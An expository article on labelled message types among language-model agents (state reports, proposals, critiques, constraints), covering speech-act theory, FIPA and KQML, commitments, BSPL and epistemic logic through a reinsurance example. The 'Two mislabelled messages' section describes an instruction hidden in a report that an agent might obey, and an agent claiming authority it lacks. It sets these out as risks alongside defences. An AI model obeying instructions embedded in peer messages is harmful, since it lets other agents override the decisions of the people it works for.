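# Typed messages among AI agents: state reports, proposals, critiques and constraints

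## Why agents label their messages, and the four types

In computer science, an agent is a program that receives information, chooses actions and can send messages to other agents. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions. Designers who put several agents on one task usually give them different knowledge and responsibilities, such as road maps for one agent and the timetable for another. The result then depends on the joint action, which is the combination of what all the agents do at one step. If one agent picks a delivery truck's route and another picks its departure time, leaving at noon by the north road is a joint action that neither agent can produce alone.

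Agents coordinate such choices by exchanging messages under a protocol, the rules that say which messages they may send, who may send them and when. A protocol might let any agent suggest a departure time but allow only one to settle it. Software that applies this rule has to recognise a suggestion when one arrives, and with ordinary prose that is harder than it sounds. Suppose the two delivery agents receive the following from a third:

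> The bridge road is closed. We could send the truck north at noon. Six o'clock is too late for the hospital. No driver works more than eight hours.

A human dispatcher would probably take these as a report, an offer, an objection and a rule, in that order, but none of those readings is certain from the words alone. If the sender watches a traffic feed, the first sentence reports a closure; if the sender runs the road network, the sentence may be what closes the road. The second may offer a plan for acceptance, or only mention that the truck is free at noon. The third may be an objection that needs an answer before anyone acts on an earlier plan, or it may just give the hospital's opening hours. The last could describe what drivers do, repeat an old rule or impose a new one. An agent could schedule a nine-hour shift if it read that sentence as a description, but not if it read it as a rule.

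One remedy is for the sender to split the text into four messages and give each a message type, a separate label from the content that identifies the kind of act the message performs.

### What a sentence says and what it does

The separation comes from the philosophy of language. In lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin complained that philosophers had treated statements as if their only purpose were to describe something truly or falsely. Saying "I resign", for example, is itself a resignation when the right person says it on the right occasion. Austin distinguished the locutionary act (uttering words with a certain meaning) from the illocutionary act, which is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as warning, promising or ordering. The same words can have several such forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example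 "You'll be more punctual in the future", which a hearer may understand word for word without knowing whether it is a prediction, a command or a threat.

*A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (Searle, 1975) shows why the difference matters with an example of two lists. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The lists may match word for word. Suppose both say "bacon" but the man took pork chops. The detective can fix his mistake by changing the word on his list, but the shopper can't, because his list was there to guide the shopping. Searle called this a difference in direction of fit, because the detective's words have to fit the world, while the shopper's actions have to fit the words. The delivery agents face the same question when they find a driver nine hours into a shift. They should correct "no driver works more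 than eight hours" if it was a report, but send the driver home if it was a rule.

Some utterances do both at once. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of the word "foul", which makes something a foul when a referee says it and informs people of one when a commentator does. In Searle's taxonomy, the referee's act is a declaration, which changes an institutional state of affairs. The other four classes are representatives, which assert that something is true; directives, which try to get the hearer to act; commissives, which commit the speaker to a future action; and expressives, which report a state of mind. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses these classes, to sort the free conversation of language-model agents playing the game Among Us. That sorting helps researchers, but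 when the sender labels a message, the receiver can use the label to decide what to do next.

### From speech acts to message labels

Software engineers took up the idea in the early 1990s, in a research programme under the American defence agency ARPA that aimed to let separately built knowledge bases share their contents. One result was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes a message as content inside a wrapper. The wrapper opens with a "performative", a word that marks the content as an assertion, a query, a command or another act the agents have agreed on. For example, a question about the price of IBM shares begins with *ask-one*, or with *ask-all* if the sender wants every answer instead of one. The software that delivers the message ignores the content except to find where it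 starts and stops. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body set up in Switzerland in 1996, developed a successor, FIPA-ACL. FIPA's *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002) lists 22 acts, including *inform*, *request*, *propose* and *reject-proposal*, and defines each formally by the sender's beliefs and intentions.

Neither language won the commercial following its backers had hoped for, and the Swiss organisation dissolved in 2005. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) attributes the failure to definitions that nobody could verify from outside, the heavy shared vocabularies the languages demanded, and a poor match with the way the Web works. According to *CoordX Types* (2026), the KQML paper and FIPA's specification of message structure also fail to define how a receiver can authenticate a message, so a label did not prove who had attached it.

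The standards that developers now use are lighter. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents across organisations. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) criticises both for standardising the message format but leaving the receiver to interpret the content. For example, two agents can exchange a well-formed request to book a flight to New York without any assurance that they mean the same thing by "book" or "New York".

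Language models also made it possible to do without labels. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a FIPA message, which begins with the word *request* followed by a structured query about a price, with the plain sentence "Find out how much item 66A costs!" A language model can work out that the sentence is a request, so developers don't have to agree on a vocabulary, and agents can handle situations that no standard covers. Bădică and colleagues regard both as real gains, but they warn that plain text can be ambiguous, that the same prompt can produce different responses on different occasions, and that unstructured text leaves room to hide malicious instructions.

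Prakash (2026) argues more narrowly in *From Debate to Deliberation* that when language-model agents debate in free text, the protocol cannot tell a challenge from a proposal, even though each agent may well understand that another is objecting. The protocol therefore cannot enforce a rule such as "nobody acts on a plan while a challenge to it is open". This seems the better argument for labels now that models read so well. Even if every agent understands the sender's intention, the surrounding software and anyone who reviews the log later still need something they can check.

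### Dong's four types

The four message types come from Dong (2025), *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments*, a paper about reinsurance, the insurance that insurance companies buy so that one hurricane does not ruin them. Deciding on a reinsurance contract requires legal reading, storm simulation, pricing and a check against the rules on how much capital a company must hold. Dong assigns these jobs to different language-model agents and gives every message one of four types: State, Proposal, Critique or Constraint. Dong illustrates the types with the pricing of a contract for coastal wind damage.

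| Type | What the message does | In the pricing of the coastal contract |
|---|---|---|
| State report | Gives part of the state of the world | The hazard agent sends round the yearly losses that its storm models produce |
| Proposal | Puts forward a candidate decision | The pricing agent suggests a rate and terms |
| Critique | Challenges a proposal or asks for a revision | The portfolio agent objects that the company is close to its limit for that coast |
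| Constraint | Passes on a norm or a limit | The capital agent replies that the proposal would breach the solvency rules |

The agents work in rounds. In each round they read the messages, update their picture of the situation and the norms, run any simulations they need, and then send new messages or act. The pricing agent revises its proposal until every critique is resolved and the proposal satisfies every active constraint. This stopping rule depends on the labels, since a program can only count the open critiques if it can distinguish them from other messages.

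Dong sorts the types into two groups by their effect on the receivers. State reports and proposals "act as public announcements", a term from the logic of knowledge for a true message that everyone receives and sees everyone else receive. A plain fact announced this way becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Dong says a state report refines the other agents' beliefs about the world, while a proposal refines their beliefs about what the sender intends to do.

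Constraints and critiques are normative signals, messages that agents use to say what is required or that something is unacceptable. A constraint contains a norm, a rule such as a minimum capital requirement that makes some action obligatory, permitted or forbidden. An agent uses a critique to withhold acceptance or ask for a change, which moves the group towards a joint action that the norms allow.

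The two groups overlap somewhat. Elsewhere in the paper, Dong also credits critiques with helping agents revise their beliefs, which would put critiques partly in the first group. Dong's constraints mostly pass on rules that a regulator or the company has already made. The capital agent is therefore closer to reporting a rule than making one, although its message may be how the pricing agent first learns of the rule. The paper describes the two roles in a few lines and gives no procedure for computing what a receiver should believe, or may do, after receiving each type of message.

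Other schemes divide messages differently, and some have more than four types. *μACP* (2026) has four types: *ping*, *tell*, *ask* and *observe*. It argues that these suffice to encode FIPA's acts, within limits on the acts' complexity. *Consilience* (2026) also has four: *challenge*, *clarify*, *seek evidence* and *route*. A controller uses them to get more information from an agent that has not yet said enough. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives eight, modelled on FIPA's. Prakash has fourteen in six families and argues that a group goes wrong in a particular way if any family is missing. Without critical acts, for example, it agrees on plans that nobody has tested.

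Each list reflects the work its designer had in mind. Dong's list has no type for questions, for which KQML offered several performatives, so an agent that lacks a fact has no labelled way to ask for it. Prakash's agents deliberate about open problems and have no act for laying down a binding rule. The nearest is *ground*, which ties a point to evidence or to a constraint. A separate label for rules makes sense in reinsurance, where regulators set hard limits on what a company may sign.

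### Three agents and one contract

Dong's pricing task has seven roles, but it can be reduced to three agents and still keep the features that matter for the four types. Different agents still know different things, and the decision still requires more than one of them.

An insurer of coastal houses wants to pass on some of its storm risk through a contract that covers losses of up to 100 million dollars. A reinsurer is willing to take part of it, and three of its agents, called Hazard, Capital and Pricing, decide on the terms. Two facts bear on the decision. The hazard, meaning the danger of a destructive storm on that coast, is either low or high. The reinsurer's capital buffer, meaning the money it has beyond what its existing obligations require, is either thin or ample. This gives four possible worlds, where a possible world is one complete combination of the facts under discussion.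 In fact the hazard is high and the buffer is thin.

The Hazard agent has run the storm models and knows the first fact. The Capital agent has the accounts and knows the second. The Pricing agent knows neither. Here, "knows" means only that the fact is true in every world consistent with the agent's information.

| Possible world | Hazard agent | Capital agent | Pricing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard high, buffer thin (actual) | open | open | open |
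| Hazard high, buffer ample | open | ruled out | open |
| Hazard low, buffer thin | ruled out | open | open |
| Hazard low, buffer ample | ruled out | ruled out | open |

No agent can identify the actual world from its own information alone. But all three know how the information is distributed, so the Pricing agent, for instance, is sure that the Hazard agent knows the hazard level, whatever it is.

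The decision has two parts. Pricing sets the rate, which is the price of the cover as a percentage of the 100 million, at 4, 5 or 6 percent. Capital sets the share of the contract that the reinsurer takes on, at 10, 20 or 30 percent, and leaves the rest to other companies. Hazard sets nothing and contributes only messages. Three rates and three shares make nine joint actions, which can be written with the rate first:

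| | Share 10% | Share 20% | Share 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rate 4%** | (4, 10) | (4, 20) | (4, 30) |
| **Rate 5%** | (5, 10) | (5, 20) | (5, 30) |
| **Rate 6%** | (6, 10) | (6, 20) | (6, 30) |

At (5, 20) the reinsurer earns 1 million dollars and may have to pay out up to 20 million. The joint actions (6, 20) and (4, 30) both bring in 1.2 million, but under the second the reinsurer could lose up to 30 million instead of 20. Whether a 4 percent rate is reasonable therefore depends on the share, which the Pricing agent does not set, and on the hazard and the buffer, which it does not know.

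## Three accounts of what a message type means

Suppose the Hazard agent sends the Pricing agent the sentence "the hazard is high" and labels it a state report. The label has to add something to the sentence. Perhaps it lets Pricing infer that Hazard believes the hazard is high and wants Pricing to believe it too. Perhaps it obliges Hazard to give Pricing a true statement, whatever Hazard believes. Or perhaps its main effect is on Pricing, which can now stop considering the worlds in which the hazard is low.

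Designers of agent languages have defined message types in three ways. The belief account defines a message type by the sender's beliefs and intentions, the commitment account by the obligations that sending it creates, and the update account by how it changes what the receivers know or must do. The choice makes little difference as long as Hazard is honest and well informed.

### Beliefs and intentions

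The best-known version of the belief account is FIPA's standard. It gives each act a precondition, which has to hold before an agent can send the message, and a "rational effect", which is what the sender is trying to achieve. For *inform*, with i as the sender, j as the receiver and φ as the content, they are:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j either believes φ is true or believes it is false, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way without being sure. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". So the sender must believe the content and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender aims to get the receiver to believe the content.

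The second half of the precondition oddly requires Hazard to have a view about Pricing's beliefs before it can choose a label. Hazard has to send *confirm* instead of *inform* if it thinks Pricing already suspects that the hazard is high, and *disconfirm* if it thinks Pricing believes the hazard is low. It also can't send the same *inform* twice if it thinks Pricing believed the first one, which rules out the common business practice of reading the agreed terms back to close a deal.

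FIPA builds *propose* and *reject-proposal* out of *inform*. The precondition and the intended effect stay the same, and a longer content takes the place of φ:

| Act | Content | In words |
|---|---|---|
| *inform* | φ | φ is true |
| *propose* | Iⱼ Done(a, φ) ⇒ Iᵢ Done(a, φ) | If you intend me to do a when φ holds, I will intend it too |
| *reject-proposal* | ¬Iᵢ Done(a, φ) ∧ ψ | I do not intend you to do a when φ holds, and ψ is true |

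Here I means "intends", the arrow means "if … then", and Done(a, φ) means that action a has just taken place and φ was true beforehand. For example, Pricing might propose to set the rate at 5 percent if the share is 20 percent. Formally, Pricing is informing Capital that Pricing will intend this once Capital wants it. Capital can reject the proposal by saying that it has no such intention and giving a reason, such as "the buffer is thin".

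FIPA's formal definition connects the reason to the refusal only with an "and". FIPA tells receivers to read the reason as the cause of the refusal, but concedes that the definition does not establish this. Capital could give "hurricanes form over warm water" as its reason and satisfy the definition, as long as it believed the statement. This is a serious weakness in a critique, because Pricing needs the real reason to know what to revise.

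FIPA's acts also match Dong's other types only loosely. A FIPA agent can only propose an action of its own, whereas Dong's proposals put forward a decision for the group. None of the 22 acts lays down a rule. The nearest is *request*, which the receiver is free to ignore.

Even an *inform* message is not guaranteed to have its intended effect. The receiver is entitled to conclude that the sender believes the content and wants the receiver to believe it. Whether the receiver believes it depends on how much it trusts the sender.

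### Commitments

*A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1999) defines message types by the commitments they create. A commitment is one agent's publicly recorded obligation to another, either to bring something about or to stand by a claim. Messages are treated like gestures at an auction, where raising a hand counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid.

Singh borrows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a speaker claims at once that the statement is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is in a position to make it. Each claim becomes a commitment. When Hazard informs Pricing that the hazard is high, it commits to Pricing that the hazard is high and that it believes this, and it commits to the whole group that it has grounds for saying so. Singh writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), where x is the debtor, y the creditor, G the group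 in which the commitment holds and p its content. Hazard's first two commitments are then C(Hazard, Pricing, G, the hazard is high) and C(Hazard, Pricing, G, Hazard believes the hazard is high).

The scheme also covers acts for which FIPA has no label. With *declare*, the sender commits itself to the claim that its statement makes the declared thing true. With *forbid*, the sender makes a commitment to the group that its prohibition binds the receiver at once. Singh contrasts this with *request*, where the sender claims only that the receiver will eventually take on the request. *Forbid* is much closer to Dong's constraint than anything in FIPA's list, and it includes a claim to authority that other agents can challenge.

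Proposals need a commitment with a condition. Researchers usually write it C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), meaning that the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. (The group G still applies, but the notation leaves it out.) A price quote is the standard case: as Chopra, Christie and Singh, in *Splee*, explain, it commits the seller to delivering the item if the buyer pays the price. Pricing's proposal becomes C(Pricing, Capital, the share is 20 percent, the rate is 5 percent) and goes through these stages:

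1. Pricing sends the proposal and so creates the commitment. Pricing does not yet have to set any particular rate.
2. Capital takes a 20 percent share. The condition is now true, and Pricing owes Capital a rate of 5 percent.
3. Pricing sets the rate at 5 percent and discharges the commitment. If it sets 6 percent, it violates it.

The commitment can also end early if Capital releases Pricing, Pricing withdraws the offer before Capital acts on it, or a deadline passes. Singh uses "metacommitments", which are commitments about commitments, to handle cases such as Pricing withdrawing after Capital has taken its share. A metacommitment might require Pricing to offer something else in place of a promise it cancels.

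A critique is harder to fit into Singh's scheme, since it isn't obvious what an objector owes anyone, and his list of acts has no equivalent. A designer could require Capital to stand by its reason and to drop the objection once Pricing has answered it, but that would add to the scheme.

### Changes in the receivers

On the update account, a message type is a rule that maps the receivers' situation before the message to their situation after it. Pricing starts with four possible worlds, and Hazard's report reduces them to two. A constraint that the share may not exceed 10 percent rules out no worlds but reduces the permitted joint actions from nine to three. Dong's classification of the four types fits this account because it sorts them by their effect on the agents that receive them.

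*μACP*, the 2026 protocol with four verbs, mixes this account with the belief account. Its definition of *tell* mentions the sender's belief, but when the message arrives, the receiver's software adds the content to the receiver's beliefs, a step that FIPA left to the receiver's judgement.

An update appeals to engineers because a program can carry it out. A precondition about Hazard's beliefs gives Pricing's software nothing to compute when the message arrives.

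### The verification objection

The commitment account grew out of an argument against the belief account. Singh made it in 1998, and in 2000 the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge framed the same problem as whether an independent observer could determine that an agent conforms to a definition. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. A standard for message types is only useful if someone other than an agent's maker can tell whether the agent follows it. Otherwise, when an exchange goes wrong, nobody can establish which agent was at fault.
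2. On the belief account, an agent uses *inform* correctly only if it believes what it sends.
3. In an open system, where different organisations supply the agents, outsiders see the messages but not the programs.
4. Seeing the programs would not be enough, because no accepted method derives a unique set of beliefs from a program's code.
5. So outsiders cannot tell whether an agent uses *inform* correctly, and the belief account cannot serve as a standard.

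FIPA's own text gives the argument some support. It says that an agent's goals and intentions may be explicit data structures or implicit in the workings of a simple Java program, where an inspector would have trouble finding them. FIPA requires all agents that claim to follow the standard to behave according to the formal definitions, but acknowledges that it has not solved the problem of testing whether they do.

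The fourth step is open to challenge when one company builds all the agents, because its engineers can stipulate what counts as a belief. They might say that Hazard believes the hazard is high whenever its latest storm run gives expected losses above a certain figure. An auditor with access to the storm runs can then compare them with Hazard's messages. The definition of "knows" for the three agents similarly refers only to the worlds that an agent's information leaves open and makes no assumption about psychology.

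This reply doesn't help with an agent from another firm, whose records the auditor can't open. It also works less well for language models. Engineers can stipulate that a language-model agent believes whatever is in its stored record, but the model may write messages that don't follow from that record, and asking it what it really believes only produces another message.

The first step is also open to question, because a definition may be useful as advice even if nobody can enforce it. FIPA's preconditions help a designer decide when an agent should speak, and its effects let the agent plan, by choosing *inform* when it wants Pricing to know something. People find rules against lying useful for much the same reason. The conclusion is also a little too strong, because outsiders can sometimes detect insincerity, as in Singh's example of an agent that contradicts itself within a short time.

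The objection still applies to FIPA's definitions as a standard for open systems, which is how FIPA published them. It is much weaker inside a single company's system.

### Objections to commitments and updates

The commitment account only partly avoids the problem. Everyone can see from the log that Hazard has committed itself to being sincere, but they still can't see whether it has kept that commitment. The commitment to truth is easier to check, but checking requires access to the facts, and only Capital has the accounts that show whether the buffer is thin.

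A commitment also needs someone who can be held to it. A program has no money to lose, and its developer can restart it under a new name with a clean record, so Hazard's commitments mean little until someone has decided which company answers for its messages. A list of commitments also doesn't settle what Pricing should believe. If Hazard's first five reports were false, its sixth creates exactly the same commitment as its first, yet Pricing should give it less weight.

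The update account describes what happens when all goes well. An agent that strictly followed μACP's rule for *tell* would believe anything it was told. A lie and an honest report with the same content produce the same update, so the account alone gives no basis for classifying the lie as a misuse of the label. The privacy problem also remains, because outsiders cannot see what Pricing now believes, just as they could not see what Hazard believed when it sent the message.

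The designer can avoid this last difficulty fairly simply by defining the update on a shared record, as the conclusions that follow for anyone who accepts every message in the log. Whether Pricing has actually drawn those conclusions is then a separate question.

### Do the accounts answer different questions?

Perhaps the three accounts are compatible. The belief account could explain when an agent may send a message, the commitment account what the sender then owes, and the update account what the message changes. If so, there should be cases in which a message satisfies one account but not another, and Hazard's report that the hazard is high provides several.

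| Case | Does Hazard meet FIPA's precondition? | Is its commitment to truth kept? | What changes if Pricing accepts the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | Yes | Yes | Pricing rules out two false worlds |
| Honest mistake: the storm models are wrong and the hazard is low | Yes | No | Pricing rules out the actual world |
| Lucky lie: Hazard believes the hazard is low, but it is high | No | Yes | Pricing rules out two false worlds |
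| Repetition of a correct report that Pricing has accepted | No, if Hazard thinks Pricing knows | Yes | Nothing |

An honest, correct report and a lie that happens to be true differ only in the first column, so whether Hazard meets FIPA's precondition is a separate question from the other two. Those two are linked, because in these cases Hazard breaks its commitment to truth exactly when Pricing rules out the actual world. But a first report and its repetition can both keep the commitment while only the first changes anything, so the two questions are still different. FIPA's and Singh's accounts each address more than one question. FIPA's intended effect concerns the receiver, and Singh's claim to be in a position to speak concerns the right to send.

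The accounts also still conflict over when an agent may send a message. FIPA makes this depend on the agent's private beliefs, but a designer can make it depend on public history instead. Chopra and colleagues give the rule that a seller may not send a quote before it has received a request for one. Anyone with the log can check this, and the rule is separate from what the quote commits the seller to. Where outsiders have to police the exchange, a rule like this should replace the precondition about beliefs, which can remain as advice to the agents' programmers.

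### What outsiders can check

The form of a message is the easiest thing to check. FIPA's *reject-proposal* must contain an action, a condition and a reason, so software can detect a rejection that lacks the reason and return it to the sender. Checking a message's place in the exchange requires the protocol and a record of the earlier messages. Checking authority requires a list of who may send what, and some proof of who sent this message. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* notes that a player who shouts "foul" does not change the state of the game the way the referee does. The truth of the content is usually the hardest to check, because the evidence, such as storm data or company accounts, lies outside the conversation.

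The Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL) provides a neat way of checking a message's place in the exchange. Older protocol languages mostly list the permitted orders of messages. In BSPL the designer instead writes down, for each message, which pieces of information the sender must already have ("in") and which it supplies for the first time ("out"). A third mark, "nil", is for information that the sender must not have. The reinsurance exchange could look like this:

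| Message | Sender and receiver | Sender must already have | Sender supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *report* | Hazard to Pricing | – | contract number, hazard |
| *propose* | Pricing to Capital | contract number, hazard | rate |
| *accept* | Capital to Pricing | contract number, rate | share, outcome |
| *reject* | Capital to Pricing | contract number, rate | reason, outcome |

The contract number is the key, and each item can have only one value per contract number. Pricing therefore can't propose a rate until it has a hazard level from Hazard. Capital can't both accept and reject, because both messages would give a value for the outcome. Nobody has to number the steps. Each agent can check its outgoing messages against those it has already sent and received, without a central controller, and an auditor can repeat the check from the logs.

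Designers can also test a protocol before anyone builds the agents. *Toolsuite* presents software that checks whether a protocol is safe, meaning that no run can give one item two values, and live, meaning that every run can finish. In one test, a deliberately faulty purchase protocol let both buyer and seller fill in whether the item was paid for. The software found this conflict, as well as a run that got stuck because no message supplied the delivery status. It would catch the same kind of conflict in the reinsurance protocol if the designer let both Pricing and Capital set the rate.

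In BSPL, though, *propose* is just a name, and the checks would run the same way if the message were called something else. Its meaning has to come from elsewhere, and Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, argue against relying on a small fixed set of types to supply it. Applications vary too much for one broad meaning to fit, so developers add their own meanings and leave them undocumented. Chopra and Singh recommend defining messages for each application and stating what each one means in terms of commitments.

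This is a reason not to rely on Dong's four types alone. "Proposal" could cover both a binding offer and a tentative suggestion, and Pricing would have different obligations after each. But the four types are enough for a program that only has to count open critiques. A designer could keep the four as classes and define more specific messages, such as *binding offer*, within them.

### A language model inside a protocol

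BSPL was designed before language models could act as agents, and programmers normally have to write the code that chooses among the permitted messages. In *Ahoy*, a 2026 workshop paper, Joshi, Singh and Chopra used a language model to make that choice. Software called an adapter sits between the model and the network. It keeps the message history and produces templates for the messages the agent may send next, with blanks for the new information. The model receives the user's goal, an explanation of BSPL, the history and the templates. It picks a message and fills in the blanks, and the adapter checks the result before sending it.

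If Pricing worked this way, the model would receive no template for *propose* until Hazard's report arrived. The template would then have the contract number and hazard filled in and the rate left blank.

Joshi and colleagues tried the system with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a handful of tasks. Acting as a buyer, the agent received quotes of 5 and 4 dollars for a pen and took the cheaper one. When a protocol offered two kinds of delivery, the agent chose express for a user who wanted the pen as soon as possible and standard for one who wanted the cheapest option. In another run, it bought goods under one protocol while arranging their labelling and packing under a second. That run took 20 messages, and no values leaked from one protocol into the other. The adapter did not have to reject any messages in the reported runs.

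That is encouraging, but the model only chose from a menu of legal messages, so much of the clean record is due to the adapter. The test covered one small model and had no comparison system. The protocol also can't ensure that the model chooses well. If the model filled in a rate of 4 percent when the hazard required 6, the message would still pass every check.

### What A2A and MCP leave open

The standards in wide use do less than BSPL to control the exchange. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 agent protocols, including MCP and A2A. MCP defines the channels between an agent and its tools, how tools register their capabilities, and the format of tool calls. A2A covers messages between agents on different platforms, capability negotiation, and agent identity. Like most of the protocols in the survey, both do much more to deliver and format messages than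 to clarify or verify their meaning. Developers handle meaning themselves, in prompts and in custom code around the agents.

Researchers disagree about how many kinds of act A2A contains. Joshi and colleagues count one, delegating a task, and call it a cardinal error to squeeze all communication into so small a set. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* treats requesting a task, updating its status and delivering finished work as separate speech acts. Under either reading, A2A gives agents no standard way to mark a message as an objection to a plan or as a binding rule. The *Layered Protocol* paper proposes a register of message types on top of A2A, with entries for proposing, accepting, rejecting and counter-proposing, but none for laying down a rule.

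A2A's treatment of identity only partly addresses authority. Pricing can be certain that a message came from Hazard without knowing whether Hazard is allowed to set limits on the contract.

Leaving meaning to the model was partly a reaction to FIPA's complexity. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a thirty-year shift in where systems interpret meaning, from the agent platform to annotated data and then to the language model. This shift reduces accuracy. The *Layered Protocol* paper tested Claude Sonnet on ambiguous questions. The model answered 35 percent correctly when it had to guess, 44 percent when it could ask for clarification in its own words, and 52 percent when a protocol made it check each question against a list of possible readings and ask about the unclear ones. The simulated user always gave the right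 clarification, so the gains would probably be smaller with real users.

### Two mislabelled messages

Hazard sends Pricing a message of type State that contains both a report and an instruction: "The hazard is high, so set the rate at 6 percent." In FIPA's terms, an instruction can't be the content of an *inform* because it is neither true nor false. Pricing should therefore reply with *not-understood*, the one act that the standard obliges every agent to support. On the commitment account, Hazard has committed itself to the hazard being high, but its report doesn't commit Pricing to a rate. On the update account, the message rules out two of Pricing's four worlds, and Pricing may still choose any of the three rates.

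So the accounts agree that the instruction has no force. A language-model agent might still follow it, because the model reads the label as just another part of the text. This is the danger of hidden instructions that Bădică and colleagues warned about. A label can't remove this danger, but a strict format can greatly reduce it. If the content of a hazard report must be either "low" or "high", it can't include an instruction.

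The case is harder if Hazard writes "the rate must be at least 6 percent". This could be a report of a rule that the company made last year, in which case Pricing should look up the rule. If there is no such rule, the report is false and the permitted rates don't change.

In the other case, the company has authorised only Capital to limit the share, but Hazard sends a message of type Constraint: "The share may not exceed 10 percent." The message is well formed and Hazard may be sincere, so neither a parser nor the belief account gives grounds for rejecting it. Under the commitment account, the fault is that Hazard, by forbidding a larger share, has falsely claimed before the whole group that its word binds Capital. Hazard has therefore failed to keep a commitment. Capital has acquired no commitment, so all nine joint actions remain permitted.

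Software can catch this by looking up which roles may send constraints on the share, but it shouldn't necessarily discard the message. Hazard has run the storm models, so its attempt to cap the share may mean it has found something alarming. A sensible protocol would return the message and invite Hazard to resend it as a critique, so that the others would have to answer the concern but Hazard wouldn't decide the matter.

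If Hazard were passing on a limit from the regulator, as Dong's capital agent does, the agents would need to know whether the regulator had set that limit, and Hazard's own authority would not matter.

The software checks only messages that pass through the protocol, so it would miss either mislabelled message if Hazard sent it another way, such as through a shared file.

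## State reports as public announcements

When Hazard reports that the hazard is high, Pricing can rule out two of its four possible worlds. Capital receives the report too, and Hazard may act differently once it knows that the others know. Logicians can calculate all these effects together by starting from an epistemic model, which describes what every agent knows before the message, and applying a rule that updates the model when the message arrives.

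### What the agents know at the start

An epistemic model has three parts:

- a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world
- for each agent, a division of the worlds into groups, where the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group
- a record of which facts hold in which world

In the reinsurance example, the two high-hazard worlds form one group for Hazard, and the two low-hazard worlds form another. Capital's groups divide the worlds by buffer in the same way. Pricing has one group of all four worlds.

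As before, an agent i knows a sentence φ, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true in every world that i's information leaves open. At any given world, those are the worlds in i's group. The sentence φ can be about knowledge, so the definition also covers what agents know about each other's knowledge. For example, Pricing knows that Hazard knows the hazard level, because at each of the four worlds in Pricing's group, Hazard's group contains only worlds with the same level.

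Under this notion of knowledge, an agent knows everything that follows from its information, however long the proof. Language models often miss such consequences. The formal model therefore describes what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the messages, and a real Pricing agent may conclude less.

### Deleting worlds

The rule for changing the model comes from *Logics of public communications* (Plaza 2007, first printed in 1989). Plaza imagines an agent making a statement in a conference room where all the agents are present. The statement deletes every world in which it is false. The agents' groups lose those worlds but are otherwise unchanged, and the facts in the remaining worlds stay the same.

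Strictly, when agent i makes a statement φ, Plaza deletes the worlds in which i does not know φ, because an honest agent only says what it knows. This makes no difference to Hazard's report, since Hazard knows that the hazard is high in exactly the worlds where it is high. It would matter if Pricing thought the storm models might still be running, because there would then be worlds in which the hazard is high but Hazard doesn't know it yet. Hazard's report would delete those too, and Pricing would learn that the run had finished.

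The notation [φ]ψ means "after the announcement of φ, ψ holds". Its truth condition is:

M, w ⊨ [φ]ψ if and only if: M, w ⊨ φ implies M|φ, w ⊨ ψ

Here M is the model, w is a world in it, ⊨ means "makes true", and M|φ is the model that remains after deleting the worlds where φ is false. If φ is true at w, then [φ]ψ is true there exactly when ψ is true at w in M|φ. If φ is false at w, [φ]ψ is automatically true, because a truthful agent could not have announced φ.

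One law shows how to work out in advance what an agent will know. Logicians call it a reduction axiom, because it replaces a sentence about knowledge after an announcement with one about knowledge before it:

[φ]Kᵢψ ↔ (φ → Kᵢ[φ]ψ)

Agent i will know ψ after a true announcement of φ exactly when i already knows that, if φ is true, ψ will hold after the announcement. If ψ is a plain fact, i only needs to know beforehand that ψ is true if φ is. For example, Pricing won't know that the buffer is thin when it hears that the hazard is high. It would have to know already that a high hazard comes with a thin buffer, and it doesn't, because one of the worlds it considers possible combines a high hazard with an ample buffer.

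Similar axioms cover plain facts, "not" and "and". A program can apply them repeatedly to translate any sentence about announcements into one about the agents' present knowledge. The translation can be exponentially longer than the original (Lerouvillois and Straßburger, 2026, *Going Deep Inside Public Announcement Logic*), so it is often easier to delete the worlds where the announcement is false and look at what is left.

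### From four worlds to one

Suppose Hazard announces that the hazard is high, and Capital then announces that the buffer is thin.

| | At the start | After "the hazard is high" | After "the buffer is thin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds left | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Hazard knows | the hazard | the hazard | both facts |
| Capital knows | the buffer | both facts | both facts |
| Pricing knows | neither | the hazard | both facts |

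The first report leaves two possible worlds, one with a thin buffer and one with an ample buffer. Capital can tell these apart, so it now knows the whole situation, even though Hazard's report did not mention the buffer. Hazard learns nothing new about the storm or the accounts, but it knows that the other two agents, which did not know the hazard before, now do. All three agents also know that Capital knows the whole situation and that Hazard and Pricing still don't know the size of the buffer, so Pricing knows it can ask Capital.

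The second report removes the world in which the buffer is ample. In the one remaining world, all three agents know both facts, and each knows that the others know them.

Anyone who combined what Hazard and Capital knew at the start could have identified the actual world. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) call information that a group holds in this way distributed knowledge, and treat most communication between computers as a way of moving facts from this state towards common knowledge.

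### Common knowledge

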